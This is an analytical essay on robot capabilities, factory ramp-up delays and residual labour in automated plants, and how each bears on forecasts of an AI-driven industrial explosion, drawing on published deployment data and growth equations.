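Epoch AI's reviewers chose concrete tasks, looked for the best robot of any shape at each one, and placed each task in one of five categories: early research, significant limits in the laboratory, validation in the laboratory, pilot deployment, and production deployment. They left out robots that follow a script or are controlled by a human, which excludes most industrial robots in use today.

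| Task | Rating | Best results | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | 100% with four types of rigid connector, outside a case | 27 seconds per connector |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions one type of plank while a person drives the screws | Not given |
| Insert small objects such as keys | Significant limits in lab | 83% for threading shoelaces; about 52% on average across a set of difficult tasks | 3 to 5 times slower than a person |
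| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | Over 95% in a one-hour unedited video | About 4 times slower |
| Pick varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Close to a person's |

The cable rating partly reflects a hard test. The reviewers wanted a robot to connect three types of cable in a cramped case so that the computer would start, and no robot has tried this. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, impressed them more. It uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The connectors hang on cables that twist and sag, so this is the closest published match to the seat wiring that Tesla's workers had to take over.

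Success at inserting small objects is hard to interpret, because most demonstrations use the same objects every time. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a padlocked box and a door with a key, taking about five times as long as a person. The robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, and the reviewers concluded that the company had probably trained it on those particular locks. A conventional machine built for one lock would do the job better.

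Warehouse picking works because the company can design the building around the robot, the task is simple, and people can handle the exceptions. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items as different as books and bags of sweets, and calls for a person when it can't manage one. The figure of over 99% comes from Epoch AI's interviews with roboticists, not a published test.

The reviewers found that, across all the tasks, robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Working longer hours makes up for some of this. In a 20-hour day, a robot at a third of human speed does 6.7 hours of human work, close to a full shift, but one at a tenth of human speed does only two hours.

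They consider speed a smaller obstacle than transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks it was not trained on. Companies rarely demonstrate transfer, and Epoch AI advises against assuming that robots have it. Factories can sometimes manage without it by keeping everything the same, but building sites can't because their layout changes every day. Construction takes up almost a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Mining is further ahead, with thousands of self-driving haul trucks already at work, because steering a vehicle can be off by several centimetres, which is too much error for grasping a part.

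### What robots have done in factories

Factory results can test these ratings, although companies choose which results to publish. UBTech, one of China's leading makers of humanoids, says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The figure is more believable because it is unflattering to the company. The robot moves parts between stations, stacks boxes and looks for defects. A person has to change its hands when a new task needs different ones.

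The most detailed account comes from ZhaoFeng, a Chinese company that makes wheel bearings and uses 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics to load parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that the robots couldn't hold the parts steadily when they arrived. Fixing this took about 15,000 practice grasps and repeated changes to the grip force and the control model. A success rate above 95% was achievable in the laboratory, but oil stains, changing light and people walking past made the task harder in the workshop. With data from the production line, the robots now succeed more than 98% of the time. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

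The year's totals are less impressive. The robots ran for around 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts, or one a minute. At 37 seconds a part they would have handled about 97,000, so more than a third of the running time went to something else, perhaps waiting or recovering from mistakes. A worker taking 15 seconds a part would have needed 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work, though few people could keep up that pace all day. It is unclear from the article whether the 1,000 hours are for all the robots together. If each robot ran that long, each handled only four parts an hour.

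In October 2026 AgiBot, another Chinese manufacturer, proposed a measure that would make such totals easier to compare. The measure multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. With the skilled worker as the benchmark, ZhaoFeng's 1,000 hours would count as 250.

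At least one robot has beaten a worker's time. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a G2 robot from PIABOT Robotics that taps holes (cuts screw threads in them) in aluminium seat-belt parts. The robot does the job in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker, which would mean 40% more parts an hour if it kept up that speed. But the parts are rigid and the motion never changes, so the job resembles the ones that programmed machines already did well.

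Handling fabric is a better test of whether robots can now do the work that defeated Tesla's mat machine. Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, is trying out robots in garment factories to separate pieces of cloth and align them for sewing. It claims a 97% success rate at separating pieces of one fabric for one type of product. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that the robots can do individual steps well but can't yet run a whole production flow without people.

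Aitu estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. Davidson and Hadshar calculated five months for an ideal humanoid, and Binder's figure is six weeks. Lower wages in Chinese garment factories probably explain part of the difference. The rest is presumably because the robots fall short of the ones in the forecasts.

Figure's humanoid robots have kept working in a car plant for months, but their performance there has been modest. A Figure 02 spent eleven months at BMW's Spartanburg plant, placing sheet-metal parts for welding. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that it loaded 90,000 parts in just over 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. Those hours average five or six per working day. The robot did only this job, in a space BMW had prepared for it, and there is no published rate for a person doing the same job.

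BMW has since given the newer Figure 03 the more varied task of picking parts out of unsorted deliveries and placing them in carts in assembly order, Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* reports. Ulrich Wieland, a logistics executive at BMW, said in August 2026 that the robots were still slower than people but improving quickly. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* also quotes Ben Armstrong of MIT, who called humanoids potentially a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply.

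There is less data on Tesla's Optimus. In its report on the third quarter of 2026, Tesla said it had started making the robot on a production line in Fremont, where Tesla once struggled to produce the Model 3. Elon Musk told investors that the design still needed changes because a robot that wore out after a month would be no use. He also said the AI needed much more work before Optimus could handle open-ended tasks, according to La Opinión's *Tesla fabrica Optimus en California, pero ¿para qué servirá?* (2026). *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the hands also need work.

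Most humanoids are not doing production work. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that entertainment, research and data gathering accounted for more than three in five robots shipped in the first half of 2026.

### From success rates to faults

A 98% success rate means one failure in every 50 cycles. At 37 seconds a cycle, a Kuavo robot fails about every 31 minutes. If all 15 robots ran at once, one of them would fail about every two minutes. A robot that matched the worker's 15 seconds without becoming more accurate would fail more often, every twelve and a half minutes.

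The table applies the same arithmetic to other published results. CATL has not given a cycle time, so the ten seconds in its row is an assumption. The napkin figures come from DYNA Robotics, whose robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, according to Epoch AI.

| Robot and job | Success rate | Time per cycle | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuavo, loading bearing parts | 98% | 37 seconds | 31 minutes |
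| CATL, plugging in battery connectors | 99% | 10 seconds (assumed) | 17 minutes |
| G2, electronics plant | No failures in 2,283 tasks | 12.6 seconds | At least 2.7 hours |
| DYNA, folding napkins | 99.4% | 102 seconds | 4.7 hours |

The G2 figure comes from a single eight-hour trial at an electronics manufacturer, with no failures. As a rule of thumb, after *n* successes and no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Here that is 0.13%, or one failure in 761 tasks. This bound assumes that PIABOT, which supplied the figure, did not pick its best shift.

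Even that would be too unreliable for a long line without buffers. With 100 such stations, one would fail about every 96 seconds. The time lost depends on how the robot recovers. If each of Kuavo's failures needed a person for six minutes, the average that Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated for early picking robots, the robot would be down 16% of the time. If it noticed the dropped part and simply tried again, it would lose about 2% of its time. Learned control's clearest advantage over the machines of 2018 is self-correction, and DYNA's robot apparently dealt with its own mistakes for a whole day. City News Service doesn't report how ZhaoFeng's robots recover.

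Slow robots would lower the growth forecasts only modestly. Binder's model assumes that a robot replaces about four workers by running around the clock. A robot with 30 to 50% of human productivity, like UBTech's, would replace one or two, so the economy would need two to three times as many robots. But robots make up only 1.4% of the model economy's output. By interpolation between Binder's published cases, even tripling the cost of both robots and computing would lower growth from 0.79 to about 0.7 a year.

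The larger cost comes from slow robots holding up expensive machines. If a machine tool could take a new part every 15 seconds but the robot loaded one every 37, the tool would run at 40% of capacity. Engineers could put two or three robots around the tool if they fit. Binder's economy spends about twelve times as much on machinery as on robots, so idle machines would matter far more than extra robots.

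### Do the skills transfer to new places?

Most of the factory results come from robots that were trained on the same task they were tested on. Lou said that a robot trained on one fabric may fail with another. If so, Aitu would have to repeat the training for each material, much as engineers reprogram an ordinary robot arm.

In September 2026 Figure published a test of whether its new robot model, Helix 2.5, could work in unfamiliar homes. It sent robots into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. The robots had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them away, or make a bed. Figure fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each task and used it unchanged in all 30 homes. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copies the results from the company's report.

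Figure kept the test's toys, towels and bedding out of the training examples for the tasks and fixed the grading criteria before the test started, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task, and as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure also ran the same test on a version of the model with the same fine-tuning data but no pretraining.

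| Task | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Long tasks, like long production lines, make each step look less reliable than it is. If the toys are independent of each other, a 40% chance of collecting 14 of them means about a 94% chance for each toy. The 5% success rate without pretraining corresponds to about 81% for each toy. Pretraining therefore multiplied complete successes by eight and cut mistakes per toy to about a third. The reduction in mistakes per toy is more useful for predicting how a robot would perform at a station that does one thing.

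A 6% failure rate per object is still far too high for a factory, though a factory would have much less variety than 30 strangers' living rooms. The test covers new homes and objects but not new tasks. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent reviewers have checked the company's own figures. Still, the comparison with and without pretraining is better evidence than a demonstration video, because the two versions differed only in pretraining.

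Further progress depends partly on data. City News Service estimates that a general-purpose model needs tens of millions of hours of data from real robots, and that only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. Figure hopes to avoid this shortage by training on recordings of people. Its *Introducing Index* explains that contributors film everyday activities with a phone app. Figure pretrained its Helix 2.5 model only on these recordings.

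Леви reports in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* that the collection was growing by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate it would gain some 50,000 hours a day and pass the world's total of robot data in ten days. An hour of video is worth less than an hour of robot data, partly because video doesn't record what the person's fingers feel. Nobody has established how large the difference is.

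### Control, or touch and hands?

Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Binder argues that control has been the bottleneck all along. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement at great cost. Machines could do skilled work when people controlled them. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and others have used remote machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

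Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch. Today's robot hands are better. He adds that an AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered most of the skills that robots need, such as spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks and others argue that robots still lack adequate touch and hand hardware. Ludovic Righetti of New York University supports the point about touch in Hindustan Times, saying that robot hands can be extremely dexterous but can't match the sensitivity of human ones. A person can easily find a grain of sand by touch. Giving robots that ability would require better sensors and new software to interpret their signals, so even on this view part of the problem is control.

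The Helix 2.5 comparison supports Binder. With the same task data and the same test, a better-trained network raised success from 8% to 56%. ZhaoFeng's experience also supports him, since practice and adjustments, rather than new hands, solved its gripping problem. There is also some evidence that general AI abilities carry over to robots. OpenAI's language model Astra was not designed to control robots, but when researchers connected it to an arm and a camera, it taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. However, small errors matter less in a painting than in fastening a bolt.

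Developers' own choices, however, suggest that touch matters. Figure gave its robots force feedback to supply what it called a basic sense of touch, and later added fingertip sensors and palm cameras. It probably would not have done so if head cameras and better training were enough. City News Service reports that investors have been moving money from complete humanoids to dexterous hands, touch sensors and AI models. UBTech is developing a hand that could do several jobs without a person swapping it. None of this shows that touch is indispensable, but developers evidently consider it worth paying for.

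Binder's examples show that machines without human hands can do skilled work, but not how fast or how cheaply. An amputee with a hook also feels the load through the arm, and often has another hand. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. If remotely controlled arms had matched human hands in speed and cost, manufacturers could have hired distant workers at low wages to assemble cars through them. The high price of the machines may explain why they didn't. Righetti's laboratory paid about $1 million for a humanoid in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent now costs around $50,000.

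Two experiments would tell us more than either set of examples. In the first, skilled people would do an assembly job by remotely controlling a current robot, and researchers would compare their speed and error rate with those of people using their own hands. A large gap would suggest that the hardware is the limit, because we know of no better controller than a skilled person. The second would repeat Figure's comparison, but with touch sensors on and off rather than with and without pretraining.

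Better control does little to make robots more durable. Reflex, a robotics company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bent once a second would reach 20 million in less than eight months of continuous work. Binder's calculations assume that robots run almost without pause, but Musk's worry about a robot that wears out in a month suggests that Tesla's robots are not yet close to doing so.

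When an industrial explosion could start depends partly on whether control or hardware is the main obstacle. If it is control, a company could send better software to every robot it had already built, and capable AI would improve factory work within months. If it is hands, touch sensors or the durability of joints, engineers would have to design and test new parts, and factories would have to mass-produce them. AI might speed up the design, but wear tests take time and production of the new parts would have to ramp up. The evidence so far suggests control was the larger obstacle for gripping and placing known parts, while hardware still limits speed, variety and working life.

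## How long does a new factory take to reach full output, and what does that do to the doubling time?

Even if robots could do every job in a car plant, they would still need a plant to work in. Building and equipping a factory takes months or years, and the production line then takes more months to reach its planned rate. A company with one troubled factory goes through these delays once, but in an industrial explosion every new generation of factories would go through them, so the delays could permanently slow growth as well as postpone it.

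### Building and converting factories

With unlimited money, a new factory in China would take six to nine months to build, according to Denain and Rivière. Ten to twelve months is more usual there, and similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant is one of their better precedents, because assembling a car is closer to assembling a humanoid than most factory work is. It began trial production eight months after groundbreaking. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives 168 days, or about five and a half months, for building the same plant. The rest of the eight months probably went into installing and testing the machinery.

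Converting an old car plant is often the quickest way to get a factory running in the West. Ford took eight to ten months to switch its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles. Compared with building a new plant, conversion saves more than a year in the United States and almost nothing in China. It also works only while there are old plants to convert. An economy that doubles in a year has to add as much capacity as it started with, and after the first doubling or two most of that would have to come from newly built factories.

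Factories in China and the West use much the same machinery, so most of the gap in building times probably comes from permits, contractors and the distance to suppliers. None of these is a physical limit. Forethought notes that very ambitious factories already take less than a year to build, though building faster may cost more.

### From the first unit to the planned rate

Experienced carmakers take a few months to return to their earlier output after launching a new model. McAlinden and Smith collected monthly output for 30 launches in the United States and Canada between 1992 and 1996, by Chrysler, Ford, General Motors, Honda and Toyota. The plants ran at about 85% of capacity on average before the changeover, and took four months from the start of production to get back to that level. Honda was the quickest. Chrysler and GM lost the most output and took the longest, partly because several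 of their launches replaced very old vehicles or plants.

Bigger changes took much longer. Plants that switched from cars to light trucks often closed for up to two years before they returned to full capacity. McAlinden and Smith thought the body shop was likely to be the greatest obstacle to a fast changeover, although it is the most automated part of the plant. A carmaker could avoid much of the expense by designing the new body around the old locating points and assembly sequence, so that most of the changes were to software.

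These were established plants with trained workers, and most were replacing one car with a similar one. Juerging describes a harder situation, common in high-tech industries, in which short product lives push companies into full-scale production before they understand the process well, and many of the first units are defective. A newly automated factory is more likely to resemble this case than a Honda changeover.

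Tesla reached its target of 5,000 Model 3s a week about six months late, when it built 5,031 in the last seven days of June 2018 (Tesla 2018). Over the first half of 2018, Model 3 output fell short of Tesla's original schedule by about 18 weeks of production at the planned rate, or four months.

Tesla also expected its average output to be lower than in its one good week. It forecast 50,000 to 55,000 Model 3s for the third quarter of 2018, or about 3,850 to 4,230 a week. That was roughly 80% of its original target, more than a year after the first cars. Spiria reports that Tesla still hoped to reach 6,000 a week by the end of August.

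Even so, Tesla grew quickly during the worst of its trouble. It delivered just over 22,000 cars in the second quarter of 2017, 53% more than a year earlier (Tesla 2017). Teslarati's *Tesla releases Q2 2018 production numbers* gives 40,740 for the same quarter of 2018, an increase of about 85%. Nearly all of the increase came from the Model 3. A company can miss its targets badly and still almost double its sales in a year if it starts small and people want the product. Tesla then built its Shanghai plant in months.

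### The dip after factories adopt AI or robots

Car launches show how long one production line takes to settle. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether factories in general get worse before they get better when they adopt new technology. It combines US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 with records of how the businesses performed, and measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the inputs a plant uses.

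Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. McElheran and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. That comparison could mislead because plants that choose AI differ from those that don't, so the researchers also used a statistical method that isolates plants whose decision depended on whether they had people with AI skills. The estimated loss for those plants was about 44%. The researchers don't consider this typical, and they expect digitally advanced plants to do much better.

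The losses reflected real disruption, not just an accounting effect. Plants that adopted AI held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants suffered most, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had previously worked well. Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, an extra standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021.

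This evidence helps the forecasters more than it first appears to, because an industrial explosion would rely on new plants, which have no old routines to lose. But the AI in these surveys mostly made predictions and recommendations and did not run factories. The data end in 2022 and don't show the year each plant adopted AI, so the researchers can't say how many months the dip lasts.

European profits followed a similar pattern. *The Effect of Robot Adoption on Profit Margins* covers industries in 25 EU countries from 1995 to 2017 and reports that margins fell as robot use rose, up to a point, and then recovered. Margins are a poor measure of physical output, though, because they may shrink even when a factory is working perfectly well. In the University of Cambridge's *Robots cause company profits to fall*, Velu, one of the researchers, explains that competitors soon copy a cheaper process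 and prices come down.

### How many robots by 2030?

Before robots can build factories, people have to build many robots. Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly people could do this if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They leave out AI systems that might direct it better, and they mostly set aside robots building robots, which they expect to speed up the expansion after the first few waves of production. Their estimates are therefore much more useful for judging when an industrial explosion could start than for judging how fast it would go afterwards.

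Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but the number has been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of robot arms, a mature industry, takes about eight years to double.

They then looked for cases where a shock forced manufacturers to produce complex goods much faster. The doubling times in the last column follow from their growth figures.

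| Case | Yearly growth before the shock | Yearly growth after it | Doubling time after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
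| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. For robots, this implies doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature types such as arms, and 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots. The drone row seems inconsistent with their own account, in which production started in small workshops and grew to more than two million a year. That row may cover a broader category than the drones used in Ukraine.

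Wartime tank output doubled in under a year because governments took over existing car factories and workers, which reduced other production. An economy can't grow this way when every sector has to expand at once. The rubber case is closer to starting from scratch, and the United States needed four years to build that industry even with government money and wartime urgency.

Denain and Rivière also checked which components would run out. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The tightest limit is precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Each humanoid in their design uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. Factories make about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year,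 even if every reducer went into a humanoid. That is about 30 times the 2025 output of humanoids. Torque sensors would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors to about 4.5 million.

How much the supply of reducers limits robot production depends on the robots' design. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied such hands, demand for reducers per robot could triple. Simple grippers would make a fast expansion easier, but the earlier evidence on touch and hands suggests that they would also leave more jobs to people. Denain and Rivière think reducer production is much easier to scale up than computer chip production because it needs less precision and no clean rooms. They expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think strong demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

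One scenario assumes a demand shock at the end of 2027, when humanoid production might have reached 200,000 a year. Much of 2028 would go into building factories.

| Humanoids per year at the end of 2030 | Their judgement | Implied doubling time of production from the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 9–12 months |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducers and factories arrive on schedule | 6–8 months |
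| Over 15 million | Needs unusually good luck and probably simple hands | Under 6 months |

These figures are somewhat lower than the 10 to 30 million estimated from the wartime cases alone, so the physical limits do slow things down.

Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This estimate assumes that RoboFab will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. At the 150 to 500 robots a year it makes now, the same output would need 12 to 40 times as much floor space. The assumption is reasonable, since car factories make about as many vehicles per square foot as RoboFab would make robots, but it takes a successful ramp-up for granted.

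UBTech, whose Walker robots already work in factories, made the same bet when it opened a plant in the Chinese city of Liuzhou in September 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) gives the plant's floor area as 14,000 square metres and its target as more than 10,000 robots a year. That is about 0.07 robots per square foot a year, close to Denain and Rivière's 0.09. At the planned pace of one robot every ten minutes, the line could make 10,000 in about 1,700 hours, which a single shift could cover in a year. Running day and night, it could make five times as many.

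### What a delay does to the growth rate

A simple example, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how much the waits for construction and ramp-up would slow an economy that builds itself. It is based on the one-sector equation that Binder uses to explain construction delays in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

Suppose that working machines produce new machines worth 80% of their own value every year, close to Binder's central von Neumann growth rate of 0.79. Each new machine starts work only after a delay of *L* years. The machines that start work today were therefore made *L* years ago, when the stock was smaller. If the stock grows at a rate *r*, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−*rL*), so

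*r* = 0.8 × e^(−*rL*).

With a one-year delay, for example, *r* is 0.49. At that growth rate, the stock a year ago was 61% of today's, and 61% of 0.8 is 0.49.

| Delay | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months |

The delay in the table is an average, so it is shorter than the time from groundbreaking to full output. Binder points out that builders use materials gradually, so in a six-month project the average piece of equipment or concrete waits only three months. Similarly, if output rises steadily from zero to the planned rate over six months, the factory loses as much output as if it had stood idle for three months and then started at full speed.

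Real cases can be placed in the table. An eight-month build counts as four months, and a four-month ramp-up, like that of the established carmakers, counts as two. The total of six months gives a doubling time of 14 months.

Tesla's ramp-up lost more output than a steady rise would have, because almost all the production came at the end. Tesla built roughly 40,000 Model 3s in the first twelve months, which is eight weeks' output at 5,000 a week, so the shortfall equalled about ten months of production at that rate. If every new factory in the economy took eight months to build and then repeated Tesla's first year, the average delay would be 14 months and output would double every 18 months. With a two-year Western build and the same first year, output would double every 21 months.

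Over ten years, the economy grows about 3,000-fold at 0.8 a year, and about 130-fold with a one-year delay. Delays of this kind still leave growth far above ordinary rates. The delay in the equation would have to be 109 years to cut growth to 3% a year.

The equation assumes that every factory eventually works as planned, but some have not. GM's Vanguard plant closed without reaching its goal, and Hamtramck ran at half capacity a year after opening. If new factories never got beyond half of their planned output, growth would fall to 0.4 a year or less, even with no delay, and the doubling time would be at least 21 months. Permanent underperformance would therefore slow growth as much as repeating Tesla's first year in every Western factory. Tesla's Model 3 line recovered, so its case is better described as a delay.

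### How Binder treats delays

Binder's full model agrees closely with the simple equation. He splits capital into two groups, buildings and everything else, each with its own delay. The two have roughly equal weight in his fastest-growing economy, so delaying either one slows growth by a similar amount. A three-month delay for both groups cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.66 a year, and a six-month delay cuts it to 0.58. With a delay of two years for buildings and six months for everything else, growth is 0.46 a year.

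His central case assumes a delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. One month looks short, because it has to cover transport, installation and commissioning (testing the equipment and getting it running). If equipment instead took six months to become fully productive, with the delay for buildings unchanged, growth would be 0.58 per year rather than 0.66, and the doubling time would rise from about 12.6 months to 14.3. Even a five-month error in the equipment delay would therefore change his result by less than two months.

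The transition from today's economy is more sensitive to delays. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years would lengthen the first doubling of utilities output from 2.4 years to about four. This is because companies would have to build more machine shops and metal works before they could build the power stations, and each step would have to wait for the one before. Later doublings are faster. If people save half their income and the delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

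Binder also uses the one-sector equation to show that delays matter more as growth speeds up. If better technology doubled machines' yearly output from 0.8 to 1.6 times their own value, the growth rate would also double with no delay, but with a two-year delay it would rise only from 0.38 to 0.54. If the stock of machines doubled every month and new machines took three months to start work, the stock would double three times during the delay, so machines would have to be eight times as productive as they would without it. Forethought's doublings in days or weeks would therefore require building and starting up factories in days or weeks.

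### Could AI engineers shorten commissioning?

In the third part of his series, Binder assumes that AI removes all the time spent on regulation and paperwork, cuts building times to the fastest on record and shortens commissioning about threefold. He keeps some delays because physics sets them. Concrete and furnace linings have to cure, and chip factories need time to learn how to make fewer defective chips. A wafer of advanced chips now takes about 90 days to get through a factory, so a chipmaker who changes an early step may wait most of that time to see the result.

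Software is the best candidate for a large speed-up. Bad control software caused much of the delay on Tesla's battery module line, and GM's technicians spent hours debugging while their lines were stopped. An AI system that could write and check control programs might have found some of these faults before anyone installed the machines. Engineers can also test a whole line in simulation. UBTech used a virtual copy of its Liuzhou plant in Siemens software to check that parts would arrive on time to build one robot every ten minutes.

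UBTech's simulation is weak evidence so far because, according to Le Fil Robotique, the company has confirmed the ten-minute pace only in simulation and on a line that had just started. That article is itself an automatic summary of a single report, and the software UBTech used is an ordinary planning tool, not an AI engineer. A year of actual output from Liuzhou would be much stronger evidence. Tesla's experience is a reason for caution, since its equipment reached the planned speed for an hour at a time long before it could sustain it.

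The main objection is that many faults appear only when real machines handle real parts. A simulation can check whether carts will block each other, because engineers know the carts' size and speed. It predicts poorly how often a gripper will miss a soft mat, or whether a supplier's brackets are slightly bent, unless someone has already measured these things. Magna, which builds cars for other companies, assembles early versions of a new vehicle during development so that workers can practise on them. It later builds prototypes at the plant, and experienced production staff tell the engineers about weaknesses in the design.

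Proving that a line is reliable also takes time, even for a very capable engineer. A line with 100 stations and no buffers runs well only if each station fails no more than about once in 10,000 operations. To be 95% sure of that, engineers need around 30,000 operations in a row without a failure, which takes three weeks of non-stop running at one operation a minute. The stations can all be tested at once, but every fault that needs a fix restarts the count for that station.

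At UBTech's planned pace, a station that does one operation per robot would take about seven months to test. Stations that drive screws would take much less time, since each robot apparently has more than 2,000 fasteners. An AI engineer could shorten such tests by running a station separately at full speed, though the tests would then include fewer of the odd parts and awkward timings of normal production. UBTech still puts every finished robot through more than four hours of trials of its joints, walking and ability to carry loads.

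Unlike GM and Tesla, an AI that had fixed a fault in one factory could send the correction to every identical factory the same day, so only the first few plants of each design would need a full ramp-up. Frequent redesigns, which the forecasts of accelerating growth require, would weaken this advantage.

By the same equation, if every factory took eight months to build and repeated Tesla's first year, output would double every 18 months. If AI cut the resulting 14-month delay to a third, output would double every 13 months.

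## How many people remain in highly automated plants, and do they limit growth?

Faster commissioning would do little for growth if every new factory still needed a workforce, because the number of workers can't double every year. The work that still needs people could therefore limit output. That limit depends on how much labour the most automated plants still use, and most published counts leave out some of the staff.

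### Who is still in the building

Most of the examples below come from Assembly Magazine. The last row is an estimate for ordinary car final assembly. If that stage takes ten hours of labour per car, as Bernstein's analysts assumed when they criticised Tesla, a line that builds one car a minute needs about 600 people working at once.

| Plant | People | Their work | Possibly missing from the count |
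|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Evans's flour mill, Delaware, 1784 | 2 | Pouring in grain and filling sacks | Anyone who repaired the machinery |
| A.O. Smith, car frames, from the early 1920s | 180 | Operating the line | Maintenance, logistics, engineering |
| GM Vanguard, axles, 1986–92 | 42 planned | Hourly work on two shifts | Salaried staff, such as engineers |
| General Electric, light bulbs, Virginia, late 1980s | No figure | Maintenance | Logistics, engineering |
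| Philips, razors, Netherlands | "Several" | Quality checks at the end of the line | Maintenance, logistics, engineering |
| FANUC, robots, Japan | No figure | Maintenance and dealing with trouble | Logistics, engineering |
| Typical car final assembly | About 600 at any moment | Fitting parts | Maintenance, logistics, engineering |

A lights-out plant has no operators, but it can still employ many mechanics, engineers and drivers. FANUC's figure of 600 unattended hours measures how long its machines run between visits, not how much work each visit takes.

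Chip factories, refineries and the Chinese plants known as "dark factories" may have few or no operators on the floor, but people still have to repair the equipment, bring in materials and improve the process. Those people may work for a contractor or another department, so a forecaster would need a headcount for the whole operation, not just the floor, before using such a plant in a growth calculation.

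A headcount taken while a plant runs smoothly also leaves out the people needed to change what it makes. In the 1980s IBM built a lights-out plant in Texas to assemble keyboards, but its fixed tooling could not handle variations in the product, and the project did not last long. Machines did more than 90% of the assembly at Apple's Fremont plant, but the plant couldn't adjust when computer parts became smaller, according to Jim Smith, who had argued with Steve Jobs against building it.

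The most useful figure for a growth forecast is the labour a plant needs per unit of output, compared with what it needed before. A.O. Smith's automated line used about 2.7% as much operator labour per frame as hand production. Ford's engine plant in Cleveland, which opened in 1951, cut direct labour by only 49%. A.O. Smith's result shows that a plant can need very little labour, even with 1920s technology, when it makes one rigid product for decades.

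Counting only operators can make the share of labour that remains after automation look much smaller than it is. Suppose a plant has 100 operators and 20 support staff, and automation removes 97 operators without changing output. Operator labour falls to 3% of its original level, but total labour falls only to 23/120, or 19%. In practice, support staff may even increase, as maintenance crews often did when plants automated final assembly.

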